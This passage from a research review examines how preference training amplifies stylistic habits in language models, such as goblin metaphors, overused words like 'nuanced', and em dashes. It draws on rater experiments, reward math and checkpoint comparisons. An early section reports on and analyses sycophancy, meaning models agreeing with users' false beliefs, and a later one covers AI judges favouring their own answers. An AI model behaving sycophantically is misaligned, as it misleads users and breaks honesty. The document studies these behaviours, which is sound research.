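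Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the general rule for the ideal optimum. A feature becomes more common on a prompt exactly when it correlates with exp(r/β) among the reference model's answers. For a feature that is either present or absent, the change is

f₁ − f₀ = f₀ (1 − f₀) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z(x),

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among answers with the feature and m₀ is the average among answers without it. The factor f₀ (1 − f₀) is close to zero if the reference model almost never or almost always uses the feature, which leaves little room for change unless the gap in rewards is very large.

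The rule applies even to features that the reward does not score. Suppose that 20% of a reference model's answers are playful, and that goblins appear in 4% of the playful answers and 0.25% of the others, or 1% of all answers. A reward then gives playful answers an extra 0.2 and does not depend on goblins. At β = 0.1, the share of playful answers rises from 20% to 65%, and the goblin rate rises to 2.7%. A direct preference of 52.4% for goblins produced almost the same rate, 2.6%, so counting goblins after training does not show which one caused the increase.

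Stronger optimization would make it easier to distinguish a reward for playfulness from a direct preference for goblins. At β = 0.02, the reward for playfulness makes nearly every answer playful, but the goblin rate rises no higher than 4%, the rate among playful answers. The direct preference raises it to 55%. In this theory, a reward for playfulness alone could produce the fortyfold growth in OpenAI's goblins under the Nerdy personality only if goblins had been at least forty times as common in the most rewarded kind of Nerdy answer as in Nerdy answers overall. That is possible for a rare word, but OpenAI has not published the rates needed to check.

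### When raters' preferences amplify sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues developed their theory for sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a user's false belief. Under weak optimization, sycophancy increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Strong optimization gives more weight to the highest rewards, so a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can increase sycophancy even if correcting answers have a higher average reward.

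They also work out what raters must do to create the gap in average reward. It is not enough for raters to prefer agreement in most comparisons. If their choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, the average log-odds of agreement winning must be positive, and rare but decisive losses count heavily in that average. The same condition applies to goblins. Suppose that raters choose the goblin answer 60% of the time in nine kinds of comparison, but only 1% of the time in a tenth, perhaps because the question is about a bereavement. If all ten kinds are equally common, goblins win 54% of comparisons overall. Their average log-odds are

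(9 × 0.405 − 4.595) / 10 ≈ −0.09,

so the goblin answers have the lower average reward, and weak optimization across all these prompts would make goblins rarer. If the raters' choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, their bias must also be large enough to outweigh the error in the fit.

To see how often such gaps occur, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief to each prompt. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers per prompt and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then sampled several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. On the prompts where agreement scored higher, sycophancy rose as they sampled more answers, and on the other prompts it fell. This supports the theory's prediction about the direction of change, but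 it does not show that raters caused the gaps, because the experiment started from reward models that were already trained.

### How real training departs from the formula

The log-odds identity assumes matched answers, an exact reward model and training that reaches the optimum. The first condition holds for some of the data in an experiment by Ferrara and colleagues. They built preference labels from 60 simulated annotators, most of whom leaned towards answers signed with a woman's name. In pairs that differed only in the name's gender, the log-odds of the woman's name winning were 0.95. At β = 0.1, the identity predicts an increase of 9.5 in log-odds, which would take the model from an even split to 99.99% women's names. After 1,000 steps of DPO, a small Qwen model had reached 96%, which is still a very strong habit, but its log-odds had risen by only 3.3, about a third of the predicted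 increase.

The formula does much worse with labels from real people. In MultiPref, a public set of human comparisons, answers with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists beat unformatted answers at odds of 2.7 to 1, and markedly longer answers beat shorter ones at the same odds. Ferrara and colleagues found that DPO lengthened the small model's answers by a third, from 289 to 385 tokens on average, but raised the share with Markdown only from 58% to 62%, which is within the variation between training runs. The MultiPref pairs were not matched for content, so the formatted answers may have won partly because their content was better. A raw win rate is therefore a poor substitute for the reward gap in the formula.

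Reward models also add errors. Christian and colleagues found that these models overvalue frequent tokens and appear to inherit quirks from their base models. More labels would help with some errors but not all. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) separates the error that can shrink with more data from the error that remains because the optimum itself differs from how people write. Even an exact reward model would not reveal whether raters favor a feature because they share a bias or because it has real value. Ferrara and colleagues prove that labels alone cannot distinguish between the two.

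Training can fall short of its target if developers stop early, as in the test with names, or overshoot it if they set β to zero. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) observes that with β at zero, nothing in the objective preserves diversity, so the amount of training largely determines how far a habit grows.

*ECHO* (2026), a study of preference training across 17 families of base models, found that training sometimes made a model's vocabulary collapse even though the model still ranked chosen answers above rejected ones. *ECHO* attributes this to a shift in the model's internal state that affects both kinds of answer. The training objective depends on the difference between the two, so it barely penalizes a change they share. A model could therefore, in principle, start to overuse a word that the labels never favoured.

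The theory also treats every prompt separately. If a reward applies only under the Nerdy prompt, the optimum for all other prompts does not change. OpenAI saw mentions of goblins spread to answers without that prompt, which can happen because a network uses the same parameters for every prompt. The log-odds identity cannot predict how far a habit will spread this way.

### When rewarded answers become training examples

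OpenAI found goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, and the same arithmetic shows why recycled answers matter. Suppose that a model starts with goblins in 1% of its answers and goes through reinforcement learning at β = 0.1 with the 52.4% preference. Its rate rises to 2.6%. The developer then uses its rollouts as SFT examples for the next model, which learns to mention goblins at the same rate. In the second round the odds grow by the same factor:

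0.0264 × 2.61 ≈ 0.069, or a rate of 6.5%.

A single round at β = 0.05 would have produced the same rate. Five rounds at β = 0.1 are equivalent to one at β = 0.02 and bring the rate to 55%, even though the raters' preference and the penalty haven't changed. The penalty can't prevent this, because each later round penalizes drift from a reference model that already has the stronger habit. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) describes the same accumulation in diffusion models, which are used to generate images, when developers repeatedly update the reference during training.

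Selection can strengthen a habit even without reinforcement learning. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a loop in which people pick their favourite from several outputs and the next model trains only on the picks. If people choose from a very large number of candidates, t rounds of this have the same effect as one round of reinforcement learning at β = 1/t. For the goblin preference, each round multiplies the odds by only 1.1, so it takes ten rounds to match one round at β = 0.1. With two candidates, growth is even slower. A rare goblin answer nearly always competes with a plain one and wins 52.4% of the time instead of 50%, which raises a 1% rate to about 1.05% in one round.

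Mixing in other text slows the loop and can stop it. If only half of the SFT examples are rollouts, and the other half come from a source where goblins stay at 1%, the second round of reinforcement learning starts from 1.8% and ends at 4.5% instead of 6.5%. If the developer repeats this indefinitely, the rate levels off at about 41%. If a quarter of the examples are rollouts, it levels off at about 5%, and if all of them are, it approaches 100%.

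Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove related results in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* for a loop in which people's tastes also drift towards whatever the model shows them. If developers train only on selected outputs, an answer that begins with a large enough advantage eventually crowds out all the others. If they add enough reference data in every round, the system settles into the same state wherever it started. Wei and colleagues checked these results on image generators and on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They assume the drift in taste, though they cite evidence that writing with AI changes people's tone and vocabulary. If tastes do drift, a liking for goblins among today's raters could be partly a result of the models' habit and not its original cause.

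## Experiments on raters: what people and AI judges prefer

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked 400 people to choose between two versions of a research abstract, one of which contained more of the words that a Llama model uses more often after post-training. Participants chose that version 52.4% of the time. This is the most direct test so far of whether raters like the words that assistants overuse, but the result is less certain than it looks.

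### The words and the pairs

To find the words, Juzek and Ward cut 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 in half and had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2-3B continue the first halves. Base is the model before post-training, and Instruct is the finished assistant. "Nuanced" rose the most proportionally, from 0.6 uses per million words in Base's text to 51.4 in Instruct's. The verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and 813 of those significantly more often than the scientists had in the real second halves. A few words made the list by accident, such as "radar", which is there because some of the abstracts were about radar and only Instruct stayed on the subject. Like their earlier comparison of Llama 2 models, the list reflects all of post-training, not just preference training.

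Juzek and Ward then had Instruct write 500 abstracts from each of 50 sets of keywords. They discarded any that contained "delve" or another of the 21 words from their earlier study, because readers had learned to associate "delve" with AI. They scored each remaining abstract by adding up the percentage increases of all its words and dividing by 1,000. Each "nuanced" added 8.3 points, for example, and each "underscore" added 2.8. For each set of keywords, they paired the highest-scoring abstract with the lowest-scoring one, and they kept the 30 pairs with the largest differences in score. The high-scoring abstracts averaged 7.2 points and the low-scoring ones 1.7, but their lengths were almost the same (105 and 104 words).

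Technology companies often hire people in the Global South to compare answers, so Juzek and Ward recruited participants from countries there where English is official or widely used. Nine in ten were from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. Almost half failed the quality checks, mostly because they missed an instruction hidden in the text to click a particular button. The remaining 213 participants gave 4,039 ratings and chose the word-rich version 52.4% of the time.

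### How firm the 52.4% is

Juzek and Ward's main analysis is a chi-square test that compares the ratings with 4,039 tosses of a fair coin. A fair coin would give a χ² of 9.4, the value they found, or more about twice in a thousand experiments. The test assumes that all ratings are independent, but each person gave about 19 of them and each pair received about 135, so one person's unusual taste or one badly written abstract affects many ratings.

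They also fitted a mixed model, which estimates the average preference while allowing for differences between people and between pairs. It gives an average of 0.524 with a z-value of 33.2, and they take this as confirmation. A z-value is the distance between an estimate and a reference value, divided by the standard error of the estimate. Here the reference value was zero, so the test shows only that people chose the word-rich version more than 0% of the time. An even split is 0.5, and the same standard error gives a very different answer:

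standard error = 0.524 / 33.2 ≈ 0.0158

z = (0.524 − 0.5) / 0.0158 ≈ 1.5

Chance alone would produce a deviation of this size about 13% of the time. The 95% confidence interval, 49.3% to 55.5%, includes an even split.

Most of this uncertainty comes from the small number of pairs. The model's variance between pairs is 0.006, so the preference typically differed between pairs by about 8 percentage points. With only 30 pairs, the average would have a standard error of 1.4 points even if millions of people had rated them. The true uncertainty may be larger still, because the variance that Juzek and Ward report between participants is 0.104, which for 213 people would by itself imply a standard error of 2.2 points.

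The participants chose the word-rich versions of these 30 abstracts slightly more often. It is unclear whether raters would do the same with other abstracts, which matters because training can strongly amplify a small preference. If a habit starts in 1% of answers and β is 0.02, then by the log-odds formula a true preference of 49.3% would cut the rate to about 0.25%, and one of 55.5% would raise it to 99.8%.

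The results for "nuanced" are also evidence against a general liking for such words. People chose the word-rich version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. These averages imply that about 8 of the 30 pairs contained the word. A single "nuanced" adds more points than the average word-rich abstract scored in total, so these pairs had the largest score gaps, and a general liking should have had the most effect there. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word stood out and put people off, though they had not planned this comparison and want more data.

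Even a solid preference might not be for the words themselves, because Llama wrote the two versions of each abstract separately. The versions may differ in other ways, such as how often they use sentences of the form "It's not about X, it's about Y". Juzek and Ward looked through the pairs and saw no clear pattern of this kind, but they can't rule it out.

### "Delve" and the dialect of the raters

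Juzek and Ward's earlier study, which identified the 21 words, including "delve", also tested whether 201 participants in India preferred text containing them. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote two abstracts of the same paper, one with at least three of the words and one with none. Across 607 ratings, people slightly preferred the version without the words, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.174). The margin of error was at least 4 percentage points, so the experiment was too small to detect a 52.4% preference for either version.

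Half of the pairs had a form of "delve" in the first sentence of the word-rich version. In those pairs, participants chose the version without the words about 58% of the time (p = 0.023), while in the other pairs they split nearly evenly. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already knew "delve" as a sign of AI writing. They also concede that forcing ChatGPT to use particular words made some abstracts worse, including one that claims its findings "surpass previous knowledge". Either way, the participants were recruited after the word became notorious, so their choices can't show what raters thought of it when they were helping to train ChatGPT.

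A popular explanation for why language models overuse "delve" is the raters' dialect. Juzek and Ward trace this conjecture to a 2024 article by the journalist Alex Hern. The conjecture is that AI companies hire raters in Africa, that words like "delve" are more common in Nigerian English and similar varieties, and that the raters reward answers that sound normal to them.

To check the second step, Juzek and Ward searched the International Corpus of English, a collection of texts from many English-speaking countries, and found no variety in which the 21 words were especially common. This is only weak evidence against the conjecture, because the corpus has about a million words for most varieties. "Delve" appears about 1.2 times per million words in Wikipedia. At that rate, a sample of that size would contain one or two examples, too few to tell whether a variety uses the word twice as often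 as others.

Nobody has yet shown that African raters like words such as "delve" more than other raters do. Most participants in the 2025 experiment were African, but none of them saw the word "delve", and the experiment had no comparison group from Britain or the United States.

A lasting dialect preference also doesn't easily explain why the favoured words change so fast. In Juzek and Ward's tests, ChatGPT-3.5 used "delves" 183 times per million words and the later GPT-4o-mini used it 23 times, while "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049. Juzek and Ward mention several possible reasons, including differences in method, deliberate changes by OpenAI and raters who had grown tired of "delve".

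They offer two other explanations for a preference among raters. The first is that the models may be picking up the vocabulary of a younger generation, since raters tend to be young and almost all the words were already becoming more common before language models. The second is that hurried raters who skim unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality, which would apply to any hurried rater.

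### A preference for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a more general preference, which they call typicality bias. Psychologists have long known that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. Zhang and colleagues argue that raters therefore favour conventional text even when it is no better than the alternative. They measure how conventional an answer is by the probability that a base model gives it, and write the reward as

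r(x, y) = true quality + α × ln P₀(y | x) + noise.

A positive α means that of two equally good answers, the more predictable one gets the higher reward.

To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more predictable answer usually had the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer that was one standard deviation more predictable than the other was rated more helpful about 59% of the time, a much stronger preference than the one for Llama's favourite words.

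Zhang and colleagues also examined four other preference datasets with five base models. The chosen answer was the more predictable one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. These pairs were not matched for correctness, so the chosen answers may have been better. GPT-4 labelled one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, and favoured predictable text about as often (57.5% to 60.2%) as human raters did in HelpSteer2, a successor to HelpSteer (56.2% to 60.8%).

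Even the matched pairs leave some doubt, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness. Length may also be a confounder, because the regression on matched pairs has no term for it. Later words in a text are usually easier to predict than the first few, so longer answers tend to look more typical.

Zhang and colleagues use typicality bias to explain mode collapse, in which a model keeps giving the same few answers. In their example, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee tells the same one every time. In theory, when several answers are equally good, preference training raises their original probabilities to the power 1 + α/β and rescales them. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the power is 6.7, and a joke that was twice as likely as another would become about 100 times as likely.

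That calculation exaggerates the effect because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula requires the total for the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, the matching power is only about 1.06, so the joke would go from twice as likely to 2.1 times as likely. The bias matters much more between answers that differ in familiarity throughout. If two answers are one standard deviation apart in familiarity, the reward gap is about 0.35, which at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the more familiar one by 33. A loss of variety is not inevitable, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models give answers more varied than the text they should match.

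Typicality bias is a poor explanation for models' use of "goblin", because it favors familiar text and penalizes surprising words. Suppose that "goblin" is 150 times less likely than the plain word it replaces. In a 100-token answer, that lowers the average log-probability per token by about 0.05 and the reward by 0.57 × 0.05 ≈ 0.03. The penalty is small, but it discourages the word. Typicality bias is a poor explanation for "nuanced" for the same reason, since Llama Base hardly ever used it. The bias can help to explain why models repeat stock phrases and safe jokes, but not why a rare word becomes common.

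### Ratings without a settled preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters often have no preferences to report, though all of these experiments assume that they do. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, and may answer quite differently a few months later. People also form opinions on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

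Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of this in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers. They found 44 cases in which someone had scored the same exchange more than once, with scores that differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 25 of these involved no real preference. For example, one person saw a chatbot reply to "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and scored it 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another 14 cases, the answer could reasonably be seen in different ways. One person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, and may have found it balanced the first time and evasive the second.

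Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention does not explain the raters' inconsistencies, because they persisted among people who passed attention checks and depended on the wording and type of content. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful various prompts are, the less consistent raters also gave lower harm ratings on average, so their inconsistency did not simply cancel out. But this evidence concerns numerical scores and judgements of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test preferences about style, and they accept that choosing between two concrete answers is sometimes easier.

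Raters who guess weaken a stylistic preference in the data but can't create one. If a third of the choices in Juzek and Ward's experiment were guesses, for example, the other two-thirds would have favoured the word-rich version 53.6% of the time to give 52.4% overall. Judgements formed on the spot can create a stylistic preference, because a rater with no opinion about the content may go by whatever is easiest to notice, such as an impressive word.

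### AI judges and predictable text

AI judges seem to favour predictable text more strongly than people do. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity, the exponential of a model's average surprise per token, which is low when the model can easily predict the text. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) gave AI judges pairs of answers that Chatbot Arena users had already compared. They could measure perplexity for six of the judges, and four of those favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than the users had. For most of the judges, it made little difference whether they had written the answer themselves. Newer Llama models, when tested, also favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did.

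*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found a similar difference between GPT-4 and expert raters of summaries. GPT-4 even gave lower scores to summaries of documents that were hard to predict, while the experts' scores showed no such pattern.

Predictability explains only part of these judgements. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in log-perplexity, so predictability accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. Wataoka and colleagues had suggested that AI judges favour their own answers because those answers are familiar. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by comparing answers with similar perplexity. Among the most predictable answers, self-preference remained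 clear on a set of coding tasks but nearly disappeared on a set of health questions.

The difference between people and AI judges is clearer in fiction. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected 100 stories by people and 100 by five language models. People and an AI judge rated the stories for 11 qualities without knowing who wrote each one. People rated the AI stories significantly higher for authenticity and elaboration, and their ratings for the other nine qualities did not differ significantly. The judge rated the AI stories higher for all 11 qualities and gave every AI story full marks for six, including creativity and originality.

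For all 11 qualities, the judge's scores fell as perplexity rose. People's ratings also tended to fall for almost all of them, but only weakly (the strongest correlation was −0.23). People also tended to rate stories with more repetitive grammar as more elaborate (a correlation of 0.29), so human raters may reward some repeated sentence patterns as well.

### Whether post-training changes a judge's taste

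All these judges were fully trained models, so the results don't show where their preferences came from. If preference training makes a model write more predictably, it might also teach the model to favor predictable writing by others. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested this on two small open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. The model from each training stage wrote very short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family.

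The writing did become more predictable after training. When scored by a base model from the other family, the trained models' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token than the base models' stories for OLMo-2, and 24% to 25% less surprising for Zephyr.

Further training hardly changed the models' judging. Nik Khah and Bahreini estimated how much a judge's choice depended on predictability when length was held fixed. They measured surprise in nats, the units of the natural logarithm. When asked which story was better, OLMo-2's base model was 5.7 percentage points more likely to choose a story for each nat less surprise per token, and the fully trained model was 6.9 points more likely. Most pairs differed by less than half a nat, so training increased the preference for the more predictable story by less than one point on most pairs. Zephyr's judges slightly preferred the less predictable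 story, and more so after DPO. The experiment used only ten writing prompts, and it can't rule out an increase of about 2.7 points on an average pair or 5 on the most different ones.

When asked which story was better, only OLMo-2's base model showed a preference clearly distinguishable from zero. This suggests that an AI judge's preference for predictable text can come from pretraining, before any feedback. The evidence is limited to small models and short fiction. The two stories in each pair also came from different training stages, so a judge might have been responding to something other than predictability that changed between stages.

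Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to remove this problem by producing stories of equal quality that differed only in predictability, but they couldn't do so reliably. Increasing the sampling randomness made stories less predictable but also introduced contradictions, such as a map showing a river that has not existed for centuries. When the two researchers read eight pairs blind, they preferred the more predictable story in six. An AI judge that favours predictable text may therefore do so partly because that text makes more sense, and the same may be true of the human raters in HelpSteer.

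Post-training had a large effect on which story the judges chose as "more creative". Both base models usually chose an intact story over a copy with its words in random order, but none of the trained models did so reliably. Zephyr's SFT version chose the scrambled copy 87% of the time, but when asked which story was "better", it chose the intact one 88% of the time. A developer who asks an AI judge to reward "playful" answers should therefore check how the judge applies that word.

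### People and AI judges on the same features

Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *Polyrating*, estimated how much the same six features affect the choices of people and AI judges. The human choices came from Chatbot Arena and the AI judgements from WildBench, another collection of prompts. The table gives each feature's average effect in rating points. For comparison, 50 points separated the best model in Chatbot Arena from the tenth best.

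| Feature | People | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | +40.8 | +48.5 |
| Position on the screen or in the prompt | +2.7 | +37.5 |
| Greater formality | −15.2 | −4.3 |
| More positive sentiment | +7.9 | +0.4 |
| More repetition | −4.6 | +9.1 |
| Greater readability | +10.8 | −3.9 |

People and AI judges both favoured longer answers. By the formula that Dekoninck and colleagues give for their ratings, an advantage of 41 points raises the win rate from 50% to about 52.6%, close to the preference that Juzek and Ward found. People preferred readable answers with varied words, while AI judges preferred dense, repetitive ones. Some of this difference may come from the different prompts and models in the two collections. The estimates are also correlations, because nobody changed one feature of an answer while keeping the rest the same.

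If the difference is real, replacing human raters with an AI judge could increase repetition that people would have discouraged. But *Polyrating* measures repetition only within a single answer, not from one answer to the next.

### Playful language and creature metaphors

I found no experiment on whether people like goblins, gremlins or other creature metaphors in a chatbot's answers. The preference for informal and cheerful answers in Chatbot Arena suggests that they might, but such answers need not contain metaphors.

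The closest experiment predates today's assistants. In *Love is as Complex as Math*, Zheng, Song and colleagues (2020) built a system that produced comparisons like the one in the title and added it to a Chinese chatbot designed for friendly conversation. Users found the conversation more interesting when the chatbot used metaphors, and they were significantly more willing to reply. But these users had come to chat, and people who want help fixing a slow program may not welcome such comparisons.

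When asked directly, most people say they don't want jokes at work. In *Understanding Communication Preferences of Information Workers in Engagement with Text-Based Conversational Agents* (2024), participants generally preferred chatbots without humour, except for writing stories and playing games. On average, their preference for humour was especially low for customer service, coding and looking up information. One participant said they were mostly "looking for information or help, not a laugh". But people don't always choose what they say they want, so a rater who disapproves of jokes in general might still pick an answer that contains one.

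An experiment could settle this by showing people and AI judges counterfactual pairs like the two answers about the slow program. It would need a wide range of questions. If the preference varied between pairs as much as it did in Juzek and Ward's study, detecting an average of 52.4% would take more than 40 pairs, however many people took part. Some raters would also need to see the instructions for the Nerdy personality, because a person who finds goblins irritating might still choose them when asked to reward a playful mentor. That preference would come from the instructions rather than the rater's own taste.

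## Comparisons of models before and after each training stage

Researchers can measure the effect of training itself, which experiments on raters leave out, by giving the same prompts to a model's base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints and comparing the style of the responses. For example, if the SFT checkpoint already mentions goblins as often as the final one, the later preference labels cannot have introduced the habit.

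Measuring how much each stage contributed is harder. Suppose goblins appear in 1% of a base model's answers, 10% after SFT and 50% after DPO. DPO accounts for 40 of the 49 percentage points, but on the log-odds scale SFT contributed slightly more than DPO (2.4 versus 2.2). And if SFT had already brought goblins into 99% of answers, DPO could have raised the rate by at most one percentage point, however strongly its labels favoured them.

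Even a clear increase in a stylistic bias after one stage doesn't identify the cause, because each stage changes several things at once. To isolate the effect of the preference labels, developers would have to run DPO twice from the same SFT checkpoint, using the same pairs with different labels. Comparisons between base and SFT models usually change the measurement too, since researchers prompt a base model with text to continue and an assistant with a request.

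Chance also affects the result of a training stage. The Allen Institute for AI built its Tülu 3 models on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), three SFT runs of the 70-billion-parameter version that differed only in their random seed had average benchmark scores between 70.0 and 72.6, and the developers kept the best one. Researchers who compare released checkpoints see only one run, so they can't tell how much a change in style would vary between runs.

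### Who labelled the preference pairs

A change at the DPO stage can be evidence about human raters only if people labelled the preference pairs, and people did not label them for the open models that researchers most often compare stage by stage.

For each Tülu 3 prompt, the developers picked four models at random from a pool and had each write an answer. GPT-4o then rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the chosen one, and the developers picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. This process produced most of the 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model. None of the four scales measures style, so a stylistic preference could enter only through GPT-4o's ratings of qualities such as helpfulness.

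Ettinger and colleagues mention in their Olmo 3 report that OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, used the same kind of AI judge. The answers came from OLMo 2's own SFT checkpoints and from outside models. The models listed in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) range from GPT-4o to models with under 2 billion parameters.

Ettinger and colleagues used the rule of thumb that supplied some of the Instruct pairs to make all the preference pairs for the Olmo 3 Think models, which reason before they answer. In each of the 200,000 pairs, the chosen answer came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. DPO on such pairs can teach any habit that the larger model has and the smaller one lacks, whether or not people like it.

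According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta had human annotators mark the preferred answer as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better, and they sometimes edited it to improve it further. Meta trained only on pairs in the top two categories. This should filter out many choices based on a slight preference for a word, although style may still influence which answers seem clearly better.

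| Model family | What decided the preferred answer | Public SFT and DPO checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | Ratings by GPT-4o | Yes |
| OLMo 2 | Ratings by an AI judge | Yes |
| Olmo 3 Think | A rule: Qwen3 32B beats Qwen3 0.6B | Yes |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | A similar rule, plus a GPT judge | Yes |
| Llama 3 | Human annotators | No |

The last column shows why the effect of human raters is hard to test. Outsiders can follow Tülu and Olmo through every stage, but a change at their DPO stage is not evidence about human raters. People may have influenced that stage indirectly, since OpenAI presumably trained GPT-4o partly on human feedback, but the comparison cannot detect this. People did label Llama 3's preference pairs, but outsiders can compare only the base model with the finished assistant.

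Open models may also lack the habits people notice in commercial ones. In *Not X, but When* (2026), for instance, most open checkpoints used the Mandarin form of "not X, but Y" far less than commercial models did.

### From base model to finished assistant

The simplest comparison treats all of post-training as one step. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had base models and the assistants built on them continue 500 openings from human-written texts, including news articles, student essays and short stories. They kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original.

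They then ran the texts through several AI detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text. The most accurate one, Pangram, flagged 98.5% of the assistants' continuations as AI-written but only 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. Machines wrote both sets, so the detectors must be responding mostly to something that post-training adds.

Anand and colleagues also used a measure that doesn't rely on a detector. For each word in a text, they found the longest run of words starting there that also appears in a huge collection of text from before 2023. In the news articles, these runs averaged 11.7 words for people, 7.8 for base models and 5.3 for assistants. The order was the same for all five kinds of text, so the assistants' phrasing was the furthest from existing text.

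Some of the gap in detection comes from the prompts. The base models received the opening of a piece, usually with a short label such as "The following is a short story", while the assistants were asked to write the piece and begin with given words. When Anand and colleagues gave both the same raw text, the assistants' detection rate was still higher, by 90 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B, 51 for Llama 3.1 8B and 31 for Qwen2.5 7B. The average gap for Pangram in the main comparison was 89 points, so the request may explain much of the difference for Qwen and almost none for Gemma.

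Detectors can't show which features of the text have changed. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) counted only em dashes. Twelve assistants wrote essays of about 1,000 words on everyday topics, first without restrictions and then with an instruction to write flowing prose without Markdown formatting. The table gives em dashes per 1,000 words for eight of the assistants.

| Model | Developer | No restriction | No Markdown |
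|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 3.53 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Eight published essays by people averaged 3.23 em dashes per 1,000 words, but they ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so even GPT-4.1 stayed within the human range. However, GPT-4.1's em dash use was unusually persistent. It still used 3.86 per 1,000 words in a further test that explicitly banned them.

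Freeburg could compare an assistant with its base model only for Llama 3.1 8B. The base model used 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words, and the assistant used none. The base model's figure comes from only 4 dashes in 8,186 words, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.3. The assistant's rate of zero is more certain, because the two Llama assistants also produced no em dashes in the roughly 40,000 words of the main test.

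Freeburg's explanation goes well beyond these counts. Freeburg proposes that web text full of Markdown gives models a tendency to mark divisions with dashes, and that RLHF amplifies it because raters tend to be technical people who reward prose that looks well organised. Freeburg did not test any raters or reward models, and uses "RLHF" to mean all of post-training. In the one model family where a before-and-after comparison was possible, post-training removed the em dashes, and people had labelled that family's preference pairs.

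Llama is evidence that human labels need not lead to em dashes, but the explanation could still hold for other companies. Meta's annotators may have had different guidelines from OpenAI's, and Meta's example answers may have contained few dashes. Freeburg concedes that the account is hard to falsify, since it treats a high rate as amplification and a low rate as suppression. A simpler possibility is that developers adjust the punctuation themselves. Freeburg cites a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged changing ChatGPT's rate of em dashes in response to what users wanted.

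Post-training can also remove one stylistic feature while adding another. Llama's few em dashes disappeared after post-training, but Juzek and Ward found that words such as "nuanced" became far more common in a related Llama model.

### Locating the assistant style inside the model

Anand and colleagues also looked for the assistant style in the models' activations, the numbers that each layer of a network passes to the next. They recorded these while a base model and its assistant continued the same 25 openings, averaged them for each model, and subtracted the base model's average from the assistant's. The result is a direction in activation space from the base model towards the assistant.

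To test whether this direction causes the assistant style, they removed the direction from the assistants' activations during generation and used the detectors to measure how much of the style remained. Pangram's detection rate fell by 73 to 98 percentage points in 7 of 11 assistants. Removing random directions from four of these assistants lowered the rate by at most 1.6 points. The chosen direction therefore has a causal effect on the style, at least as Pangram measures it.

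The direction affects more than style, however. An AI judge rated the altered texts less fluent and less relevant than the assistants' normal ones, and the worst were ungrammatical.

Anand and colleagues then repeated the procedure after each training stage in two model families, finding a new direction each time. The table shows how much removing each direction lowered Pangram's detection rate, in percentage points averaged over the five kinds of text.

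| Model family | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
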